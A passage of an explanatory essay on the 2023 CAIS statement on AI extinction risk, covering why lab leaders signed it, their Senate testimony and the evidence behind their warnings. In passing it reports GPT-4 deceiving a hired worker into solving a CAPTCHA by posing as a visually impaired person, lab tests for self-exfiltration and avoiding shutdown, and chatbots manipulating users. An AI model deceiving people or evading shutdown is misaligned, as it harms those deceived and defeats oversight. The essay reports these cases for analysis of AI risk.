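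It is less clear why CAIS chose "extinction" over the broader "existential risk". The closest thing to an explanation comes from Krueger, who told the Associated Press on the day of the release that he could see many ways for things to go badly, but that extinction caused by AI systems that get out of control was "historically the most controversial" (O'Brien, 2023, *Experts*). CAIS wanted to make AI's most severe risks easier to talk about, and a milder phrase would have avoided the subject that people found difficult. Unlike "extinction", "existential risk" would probably also have needed a definition, because a signatory could have taken it to mean a future in which everybody survives.

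Hendrycks used pandemics and nuclear war to make different points. He said in the press release that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to prepare for AI. He cited nuclear war as a risk that countries had reduced by working together. He also compared AI researchers to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who warned people to be careful even though, he told O'Brien, "we haven't quite developed the bomb yet".

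That last comparison made the statement easier for a company to support. Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was saying ChatGPT or GPT-4 posed this kind of danger. The danger came from systems that did not exist yet, so a chief executive could sign without casting doubt on the product he was selling.

The comparisons also had a drawback. COVID-19 killed millions of people but left billions alive, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Because CAIS had listed extinction alongside two lesser disasters, a reader could take either half of the sentence as its main claim.

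### What a signature meant

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, read the second half of the statement as its main claim. He signed it, but regretted doing so within two days of its release. On 1 June, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He thought it was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had believed he was signing a statement of that view.

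In a conference talk that spring, Schneier had grouped AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as technologies that could do catastrophic harm when people have the wrong incentives. He had that grouping in mind when he agreed to sign. He thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparisons, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

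The statement was only one sentence long, yet Schneier signed it without believing it. He was one of more than 350 signatories, and most of the others may well have meant what they signed. But newspapers counted him among the experts warning of extinction, and would have kept doing so if he had not written a blog post about it.

Other signatories who did take the long-term danger seriously had different concerns. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described worries ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to longer-term catastrophe, according to Michigan Public (2023). The environmentalist Bill McKibben thought of the climate warnings that the world had ignored 35 years earlier. He told O'Brien that this time it would be smart to think the matter through "before it's all a done deal".

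Signatories agreed that extinction from AI was possible and that reducing the risk deserved a high priority. They did not have to accept any probability, date or cause, support any law, or change anything they were doing. DW noted that CAIS had also left out who should be responsible for dealing with the risk. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI objected to the statement's vagueness. He favoured reducing any risk, but he thought that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that whoever wrote it should have been more specific.

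Altman and Amodei are unlikely to have made Schneier's mistake, since Altman had written about the end of humanity in 2015 and Amodei had read his drafts. Hassabis is harder to judge. When the statement came out, he commented that he had worked on AI all his life because of its potential for science and medicine, and that people should apply "the precautionary principle" and build it with "exceptional care". The comment, which Mowshowitz reproduces, does not include the word "extinction", and someone who agreed with Schneier could have written it. But Hassabis had run a company with Legg for more than a decade and had signed a principle about existential risks at Asilomar, so he had much more reason than Schneier to notice the word.

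### The letter they did not sign

In March the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had declined to sign a different text, the pause letter. More than 1,100 people had signed it by the morning of 29 March, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and by September it had more than 30,000 signatures (The Guardian, 2023). Very few came from the leading labs. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai would not promise a pause either.

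Altman gave his reasons at an MIT event on 13 April. According to Business Insider, he said of the letter, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with." OpenAI had spent more than six months studying the safety of GPT-4 between training it and releasing it, and he thought that taking such time was important. But he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company would not do so "for some time".

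The complaint about GPT-5 concerned a draft, so it was not a reason to reject the final letter. If Altman did not plan to train GPT-5 for some time, a six-month pause might have hurt OpenAI less than people assumed. But by signing, he would have made a promise that outsiders could hold him to, supported a government moratorium if the labs did not stop by themselves, and endorsed a description of his own industry as "an out-of-control race". These commitments probably mattered more to him than nuance, since he signed the one-sentence statement six weeks later.

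Hassabis objected to the pause itself. "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help," he later said, according to a book quoted in *williamkiely's Shortform*. He argued that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas the whole world, including China, would have to take part in a pause, and somebody would have to monitor it. He added that a long pause might even make things worse, because chips would keep improving. When it ended, a talented programmer in a garage might have as much computing power as a data centre has today.

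Hassabis seems to have meant this argument, though it is a convenient one for the head of a lab. In July 2026 he proposed that an American standards body should examine new models before launch and that the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. A coordinated slowdown with an outside examiner would address part of his objection to the pause letter, though it would not by itself stop China.

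Max Tegmark, who organised the letter for the Future of Life Institute, also thought competition had kept the labs from stopping. Six months after the letter, he told The Guardian that the executives were trapped in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected it to make them halt. A lab that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals. Signatories of the extinction statement did not face that problem, because the statement did not require anyone to stop.

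The pause letter therefore counts against the simplest version of safety in numbers, in which leaders speak up as soon as enough respected people have done so. In March they declined to join more than a thousand signatories, including Bengio. They signed in May, when the text asked for much less. O'Brien reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause, but Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the extinction statement, as did two executives who led Google's AI policy work. Because the change happened at several firms at once, one man's preferences about open letters are unlikely to explain it.

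The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because other things had also changed by May. Hinton, who had since left Google, signed only the May statement, and his support may have mattered more to the lab leaders than Bengio's alone. Musk signed only the pause letter, and Altman may have been reluctant to follow a co-founder who had walked out on him. The pause letter may also have prepared the way for the May statement, since Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with helping to make deep fears about AI normal to express. But none of these changes would have made a six-month halt acceptable to Hassabis, who thought it useless, and it is hard to believe that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would all have signed in May if CAIS's sentence had called for one.

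### The shared date

CAIS collected the original signatories' names privately and published them together, though the signatories had become concerned about AI at different times. Legg and Altman had been on record about the risk of extinction for years, McKibben had published a book warning about AI some twenty years before he signed, and Hinton had changed his mind only that spring. An observer who knew only the date of the statement could easily conclude that the same recent event had alarmed them all.

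The simultaneous signatures are very weak evidence that the lab leaders changed their minds together, because the list would have carried the same date whether they had all done so in April 2023 or each in a different year. The signatures do show that each man was willing to sign when asked that spring. This is especially informative about Hassabis, who had not publicly endorsed anything so stark before.

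Krueger had believed since about 2012 that AI could cause human extinction, and he told the Canadian committee that he had talked about it at every chance he got. But he did not set out to get the most famous people in his field to say so together until 2023, which he called "a watershed moment".

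## What did Altman and Amodei tell the Senate?

Altman and Amodei both testified to Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, Altman two weeks before CAIS published the extinction statement and Amodei eight weeks after. If the statement had made extinction easier to talk about, we would expect Amodei to have said more about it than Altman. He did, though mostly in writing. At the hearings, both men talked mainly about other subjects when they could choose what to discuss.

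### The hearing of 16 May

Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he then listed harms that AI was already causing, such as disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud. He called the prospect of millions of people losing their jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

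Altman shared the panel with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and well-known critic of the AI industry's claims. In his opening statement, Altman said the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", but that governments would need to step in as models became more powerful. Fortune, which carried the Associated Press's report that day, led with his request for regulation.

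In his first round of questions, Blumenthal read out the sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," he added. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about employment.

The 2015 post is about machines that might kill everyone while pursuing some other goal. Altman could have corrected the senator in a sentence, but he talked about jobs instead. He expected a significant effect on jobs that would be hard to predict. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks, which are only parts of jobs. He ended by saying he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future, without having named a nightmare.

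Blumenthal then asked the other two witnesses for their reactions. Montgomery described IBM's training courses. Marcus gave his view of the job market, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," Marcus said, adding that it was "germane to find out".

When Blumenthal asked if he cared to respond, Altman said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He said this was why he and his colleagues had started the company. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added, "and we want to be vocal about that." Hawley then asked about elections.

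Anyone who knew the blog post could take "significant harm to the world" to include extinction, while a senator worried about unemployment could take it to mean that. Altman's first answer is easy to excuse, because Blumenthal had asked him two questions at once and he answered the one about jobs. His second is harder to excuse, because Marcus had just made it clear which question was still open, and Altman's reply was much vaguer than what he had published eight years earlier.

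Senator John Kennedy came closest to asking about extinction directly. He told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might rush to regulate it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us" and make us suffer until the end. He then asked which two or three rules each witness would make if they were "queen or king for a day", but not whether any of these assumptions were true.

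Montgomery wanted companies to disclose their training data and test results, and Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the government requires for new medicines. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and a set of safety standards "focused on what you said in your third hypothesis". For example, he said, OpenAI had looked at whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get its files out of the company's computers. Such a model could be very hard to switch off, since nobody would know where all the copies were running.

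This was Altman's most serious answer of the morning on the subject. He treated a hypothesis about everyone dying as a sensible basis for safety standards, and he named a test that a lab could run. Kennedy had described people using AI to kill, but Altman switched, without saying so, to a model that copies itself, which could cause harm without anyone using it. Kennedy did not ask how the two dangers were connected. He asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman said he loved his current job.

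Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for the approach to AGI, and that current models did not need them. He said AGI might take a long time, but he wasn't sure. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to say which abilities should bring a model under the strictest rules, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create "novel biological agents". This was ten weeks before Amodei made biological weapons his main subject.

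Near the end, Hawley read out a list of harms he had compiled during the hearing: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. "Did I miss anything?" he asked. Before anyone could answer, he went on to the pause letter and asked whether they should stop for six months. Altman said OpenAI had not seen anything that would make training the next model too dangerous. He expected that OpenAI would at times find something it did not understand and would really need to pause.

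Marcus said that people at the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", although he did not think "that's where we are right now". Altman thought it appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current risks, but said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away and that people should also discuss how to deal with those. Blumenthal replied that, having talked to Altman in private, he agreed. "You know how much I care," Altman said. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, added that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person in a way that television did not convey.

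The private conversation makes Blumenthal's earlier question about jobs more puzzling. He had already met Altman when he suggested at the hearing that a sentence about the end of humanity might refer to employment. Perhaps Altman had not mentioned extinction when they met, or Blumenthal had not taken it seriously. Blumenthal may also have understood the sentence but wanted to talk about jobs, which his voters cared about.

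Altman used neither "extinction" nor "existential" in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He wrote at length about privacy, children's safety, factual accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. He also described a pool installer with dyslexia who credited an AI writing tool with helping him win a $260,000 contract. Two short passages on testing came closest to the risks in his 2015 post. In one, he said that OpenAI was developing tests for abilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". In the other, he said that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

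Altman did cite a stronger warning. He promised that OpenAI would be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models, citing *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the February essay in which the company said it would operate as if the risks were existential. The essay is number 47 of 50 references, so few senators are likely to have found it.

### The hearing of 25 July

Ten weeks later Blumenthal raised extinction himself. In his opening remarks, he said that people at home in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary". However much he talked about its benefits, they focused on the science-fiction image of a machine out of control. He said that the three witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears, including "potentially even human extinction", and that many other experts had mentioned an existential threat. He still worried about employment, but he now treated it as a separate problem: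 "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs."

Amodei testified alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three had signed the extinction statement. Bengio warned of "loss of control of superhuman AIs". Russell had spent a decade studying how people can keep power "forever" over machines that become more powerful than them, as he explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He reminded the senators that the mathematician Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival.

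In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei began with what he called an obvious question: why develop the technology at all if its risks were so severe? He gave three answers. The benefits could be enormous, for example in treating cancer. If the United States gave up the technology, it would only hand the power to adversaries. And the best protection against powerful AI often involved powerful AI, so a company at the frontier was well placed to develop safety methods and warn of what was coming. The second answer resembles what Altman had told Musk in 2015, with America's adversaries in place of Google.

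He then grouped the risks by how soon they might arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, existed already or soon would. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Long-term risks would come from systems that acted more and more independently. At the extreme, Amodei wrote, a sufficiently powerful AI without proper safeguards could be "a threat to humanity as a whole", known as existential risk.

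Amodei acknowledged that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", but said he believed they were "at least potentially real". He said he had signed a statement about them, as had the chief executives of other major AI companies and several prominent academics, including the two testifying beside him.

He told the senators only that the statement described the risks as "a challenge humanity should not neglect", a description that fits many problems. He did not quote the statement or mention its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and he did not use the word "extinction" anywhere in his testimony.

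He also said he would not dwell on long-term risks because they were abstract and distant, which made it hard to make policy about them. Anthropic thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, by dealing with more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". The safety tests he wanted Congress to require would first check whether a model could help with biological and other weapons, and could later check whether it could escape control. He warned that tests this strict might slow AI development substantially, but said this "may be a necessary outcome".

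In his spoken opening statement, Amodei covered the long-term risks in part of one sentence. He described them as "whether models might threaten humanity as they become truly autonomous" and noted that Blumenthal had already mentioned them. He said he wanted to focus on the medium-term risks because they were imminent and severe. He then turned to biological weapons, on which Anthropic had just finished a six-month study.

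The senators spent some time on other subjects before returning to extinction. Blumenthal's first question was about the next election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about criminals who clone a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and how musicians could still earn a living.

In the second round, Blumenthal described an AI that might decide on its own to make a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether people could develop countermeasures. Amodei answered that the first step was being able to measure the danger. He expected the risks from autonomous models to come later than the biological ones, but perhaps not "a whole lot more" than two to three years away. "I'm worried about our ability to do this in time," he said. Hawley then turned to Taiwan's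 chip factories and badly paid workers in Kenya who had screened violent material for OpenAI. When he later asked for final recommendations, Amodei told Congress to aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

Blumenthal had gone further than his witnesses when he said they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio replied that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it could take a couple of decades. Bengio also misquoted Altman as having told the subcommittee that the technology "could go terribly wrong", when Altman had said "quite wrong".

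Reporters and advocates emphasized different parts of the hearing. Bloomberg News' headline, *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), reflected the subject Amodei had chosen. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, commended the witnesses and senators for their "substantive discussion of existential risks". Both descriptions are fair, but Blumenthal, Bengio and Russell said more about those risks than Amodei did.

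| | 16 May 2023 | 25 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leader | Altman | Amodei |
| Other witnesses | Montgomery, Marcus | Bengio, Russell |
| Companies on the panel | OpenAI, IBM | Anthropic |
| Senators present | 13 | 5 |
| Questions closest to extinction | Blumenthal: what is your biggest nightmare, and do you share my concern about jobs? Kennedy: what rules would you make if someone might use AI to kill everyone? | Blumenthal: can people develop countermeasures against superhuman AI? |
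| Lab leader's words in the room | "significant harm to the world" | models that "might threaten humanity" |
| Lab leader's words in written testimony | Neither "extinction" nor "existential" | "existential risk", but not "extinction" |
| Lab leader's time horizon | No date; more capable systems "maybe not super far" away | Two to three years for biological misuse, and perhaps not much longer for autonomous models |
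| Blumenthal's own words | Suggests that the 2015 sentence may refer to jobs | "human extinction" |

### Did the statement make the difference?

Amodei's paragraph about the signatories fits the safety-in-numbers explanation. He admitted that the risk sounded absurd and immediately named other people who took it seriously. He would have had less reason to name them if he had expected senators to accept the idea on his word alone. Altman had no such list to cite when he testified on 16 May. He could have cited Hinton, who had left Google two weeks earlier, but no group of rival chief executives had yet publicly endorsed the claim.

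But the two hearings differed in many other ways. Anthropic had stressed safety from the start, and Amodei had talked about existential risk at the Fortune conference two weeks before he testified. He might well have written much the same testimony without the statement, leaving out only the sentence about who had signed it.

The other witnesses mattered too. In May, Montgomery told senators that AI was "just a tool", and even Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, thought that long-term risk could wait. If Altman had talked about extinction, he would have been the only witness on the panel to do so. In July, Amodei sat next to two famous scientists who were more outspoken than he was, so he could mention the subject briefly and leave the rest to them. Blumenthal also invited Altman to talk about jobs in May, whereas in July he raised extinction before Amodei began to speak.

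Comparing Altman's testimony with his own statements elsewhere avoids some of these problems. He used the word "existential" before CAIS published its statement. It appeared in OpenAI's February essay, in the post he and his co-founders published on 22 May, and in the joint text with Sunak that he put his name to two days later. He is unlikely to have become much more worried in the six days between the hearing and the 22 May post, so the word's absence from his testimony on 16 May probably had more to do with the Senate than with his beliefs.

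On 22 June, three weeks after signing the statement, Altman sent the senators written answers to their follow-up questions, published as *Questions for the Record* (2023). He again used neither "extinction" nor "existential". Most of the questions were about narrower matters, such as copyright and children's mental health, but Kennedy had asked for the most important factors in regulating AI, and Senator Dick Durbin had asked which rules would minimise the potential risks. Altman could have brought up the statement in answer to either question. He sent both senators the same five paragraphs, which covered licensing, testing and the burden on small firms.

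This is only modest evidence. Blumenthal had left the hearing record open for one week, so the senators probably wrote their questions before 30 May, and none of them asked about the statement. OpenAI's staff may have drafted the replies. Still, if the statement had ended Altman's reluctance to discuss extinction with senators, he could easily have raised it in these answers. He did not become more forthcoming later, either. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz complained that Altman acted as if AI posed "no major downside risks" when he testified to the Senate again in 2025.

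The hearings therefore support a weaker claim than the dates suggest. Amodei found his fellow signatories' names useful when he described a strange-sounding danger to politicians in writing, but they did not persuade him to make it his main subject. Both men seem to have judged that senators would respond better to dangers a lab could test for, such as a model that copies itself or helps someone make a weapon. Focusing on those dangers may have been good advice to Congress, and it also meant that neither man had to explain under oath how successors to his company's products might cause human extinction.

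Blumenthal's change is in one respect easier to interpret, because he chaired both hearings and had no AI company to protect. In May he suggested that a warning about humanity's existence might be about jobs, but in July he named extinction as a separate danger. The CAIS statement on extinction was one possible cause, though he had also heard from frightened constituents and read what Bengio and Russell had written. Still, he said he took the fear seriously partly because so many experts agreed, and Amodei's testimony, which he had read before the hearing, linked to the statement.

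## What new evidence did the leaders share?

In July, Blumenthal took the danger seriously partly because so many experts agreed. They may have agreed because they had all seen the same evidence. Between the autumn of 2022 and the summer of 2023, several companies released AI systems much better than anything the public had used, and two of the most respected scientists in the field said that AI's progress had changed their minds. If shared evidence explains the lab leaders' warnings, it should date from these months.

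Most of the new evidence showed that AI models were becoming more capable. People may reasonably worry about where that leads, but the makers of a model that writes better essays or passes harder exams might still control it perfectly well. Evidence of danger would be a model doing things its makers had tried to prevent, or giving real help to someone planning an attack. There was some evidence of this kind too, but much less.

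### The models and the tests

OpenAI's rivals learned from ChatGPT how much people wanted such a product, and outsiders learned how fluent the models had become. The failures that followed were mostly of accuracy and judgment. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Marcus told the senators in May about a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another had coached a user who claimed to be 13 on deceiving her parents to travel with a 31-year-old man. Such cases have very little to do with extinction, though they are good reasons to regulate chatbots.

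In February 2023, during a long conversation with Roose of the *New York Times*, the chatbot for Microsoft's Bing search engine told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. The company plainly had not intended the chatbot to behave this way, so the episode was evidence about how well developers could control their systems, but it was weak evidence because the chatbot could do little except write.

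Hinton was more worried about Google's response to Bing. The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a *New York Times* passage in which he said that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. Now that Microsoft was challenging its main business, Google was racing to release the same kind of product. Laboratory tests can't show whether companies will stay careful under pressure, but people found out in early 2023. The lab leaders were among the competitors, so each may have been alarmed partly by the others' behaviour.

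OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how they were tested. The Alignment Research Center had tested whether early versions could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and found that they were ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, with a researcher's help, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. The tests provided some evidence that a model might deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but stronger evidence that this model could not keep itself running without human help.

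Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any other widely used model of similar ability. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but if he was right, the abilities of OpenAI's best model were not a sign that the company was losing control of it.

Soon after GPT-4 came out, programmers began connecting such models to other software so that the models could carry out a string of tasks by themselves. Marcus warned the senators about one of these programs, Auto-GPT, which could write its own code and had direct access to the internet. Auto-GPT was clumsy, but people had given it that access within weeks of GPT-4's release, which undermined the old reassurance that people would be careful about how much freedom they gave a machine they did not fully understand.

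### Anthropic's biology study

The best evidence of danger from these months came from Anthropic. In his written testimony, Amodei said the company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Some steps towards doing harm require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that current models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".

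Amodei called these the "first, nascent signs of risk". He said that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting. He gave the senators only a general summary because the details were sensitive, so readers cannot judge how much the models added to what a determined person could have learned elsewhere. Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the day after the hearing.

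The testimony's finding about existing models was fairly mild, but its forecast was alarming. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all the missing pieces in two to three years unless companies added safeguards. He based this on the pace of progress, which he estimated by multiplying three factors. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together these figures imply growth of about six to 20 times a year, or at least about 30 times over two years.

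Nobody can tell from a factor of 30 which abilities a model will gain, so the forecast about biology required some judgment as well as arithmetic. The trend wasn't new to Amodei, who said he had been one of the first researchers to document it, at OpenAI in 2018. He had trusted it for five years when he learned, in 2023, how far models had advanced along it in biology.

A large biological attack could kill a great many people, but Amodei listed it as a medium-term risk and the threat to "humanity as a whole" as a long-term one. The clearest new evidence of danger that any lab leader presented that year therefore concerned a different danger from the one in the extinction statement.

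### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, as Altman also told the Senate. Those tests must have begun by mid-September 2022, more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. When Altman signed the extinction statement, his company had been studying GPT-4 for at least eight months.

This lag is a problem for the common-information explanation, which works best when everyone learns something at the same time. The public and most professors were surprised in November 2022 and again in March 2023, but OpenAI's managers had been surprised before November. If GPT-4 frightened Altman, it should have done so by the end of 2022.

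Sam Altman may have been reacting to GPT-4 when he warned of "lights out for all of us" in January 2023. He knew what the unreleased model could do and his audience did not, and he could hardly have explained such a fear in detail without describing it. Demis Hassabis gave his warning to TIME before ChatGPT's release, but he may have been reacting to DeepMind's own models. The labs were all training larger versions of similar systems, so each might have seen much the same results at about the same time without sharing them.

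People also need time to absorb a shock, so a delay of some months between seeing evidence and speaking about it is not strange in itself. But OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for half a year when Altman declined to sign the pause letter in March, and he learned nothing comparable about the technology in the two months before he signed the CAIS statement. Between those two decisions, he told senators that OpenAI had seen nothing that would make training the next model too dangerous. He did learn that spring how the public, his competitors and several governments reacted to OpenAI's existing models.

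Biology is the only subject on which the labs may have received the same private information. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), the executive chair of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific told Senator Chuck Schumer that his firm had worked with the developers of leading language models since February to reduce the risk of biological misuse. Anthropic must have begun its own study at about the same time, and Amodei testified that it was testing a way to tell other labs about such risks. This could be why Altman mentioned "novel biological agents" in May and Amodei spent much of his July testimony on biology. They could also have picked up the concern from public sources, since Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had raised similar concerns with the Senate on 8 March.

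### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio are the clearest cases of people who changed their minds because of new evidence, since neither ran an AI company and both said publicly that they had been wrong.

Hinton had spent decades building computer models loosely based on the brain. He had long thought they were less powerful than the brain itself, according to MIT Sloan's report on a talk he gave two days after his departure from Google became public. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to doing so (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He had previously thought this was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, though the range he gave CBS in March was slightly shorter.

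One of Hinton's reasons was that digital models can share what they learn far more easily than people can. People have to explain what they learn to each other, which is slow and loses a lot. Identical copies of a model can each study different material and then combine the results. They can "learn separately but share their knowledge instantly", Hinton told the BBC, as Fortune (2023) reported. He thought this was how a chatbot could know so much more than any one person.

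But digital models could share what they learned in this way long before 2023, and few people were better placed to know this than Hinton. The new evidence was how good the results had become. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) reports that Hinton had previously ignored the existential threat, and that he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, so some of Hinton's evidence was older than ChatGPT. When Lazarus met him in May 2023, Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months.

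Hinton's argument for why such machines would be dangerous was also fairly old. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* describes his concern that machines will create their own subgoals, the interim steps towards completing a task. Altman had made a similar point on his blog in 2015, but Hinton had new evidence that the machines would be clever enough for this to matter.

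Bengio's change of mind is better documented because he kept explaining it. He had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, according to TIME, and spent the whole winter and much of the spring coming to terms with how soon AI might surpass people. On 5 April, shortly after signing the pause letter, he said that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier (quoted in Matuschak, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*). At the July hearing, he told senators that "the shorter timeline is more worrisome" (IBJ, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*).

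In August he wrote a longer account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research, because it was academic and its results seemed far from human abilities. He now called this "wrong and short-sighted", and said he had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it would probably take five to 20 years.

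Bengio did not enjoy his new opinion. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and set out his main reasons for taking the risk seriously:

- Many experts agreed that superhuman abilities might be only a few years away, although they might also take decades.
- Digital machines have advantages over biological ones.
- Even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention when the harm could be so large.
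- A powerful system could be extremely dangerous without being better than people at everything.

Only the first of Bengio's reasons depended much on what had happened that winter. He could have written the other three in 2015, as other people did. He had apparently not needed to think hard about them while human-level AI seemed so remote, but the models made it seem close enough for the old arguments to seem urgent.

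Other people saw the same models and were not persuaded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. LeCun worked for Meta, which makes him an imperfect comparison, but Marcus, who worked for no large lab, also told the Senate that AGI was not that close "despite all of the media hype" and might be 50 years away. Bengio wrote his August essay partly to understand how rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly.

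### What other researchers thought

Hinton and Bengio may not be typical, because famous people who change their minds get more attention than those who don't. Surveys are a better guide to how researchers in general reacted. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI in the summer before ChatGPT's release and again a year after it.

For the first survey, between June and August 2022, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The second, in October 2023, covered six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people answered it (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Invitations described the subject vaguely so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would not be especially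 likely to respond, and most of those invited were offered $50.

In both surveys, respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming it would arrive at some point, they then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Smaller groups of respondents answered more direct questions about extinction.

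| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 10% chance of arriving | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome if it arrives: median | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome if it arrives: mean | 14% | 9% |
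| Respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment: median | 5% | 5% |
| The same chance: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |

The arrival date researchers expected moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell.

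The fall in the mean may not matter much, because answers to the direct question about extinction hardly changed. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, and their answers varied widely, so the change in the mean has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The surveys could have missed a small rise in fear, but probably not a large one.

Researchers' attitudes to safety had also shifted, mostly before 2023. In the 2025 journal version of their study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results with those of a similar 2016 survey. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then only to 70% in 2023. In both later surveys, more than half of respondents thought people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

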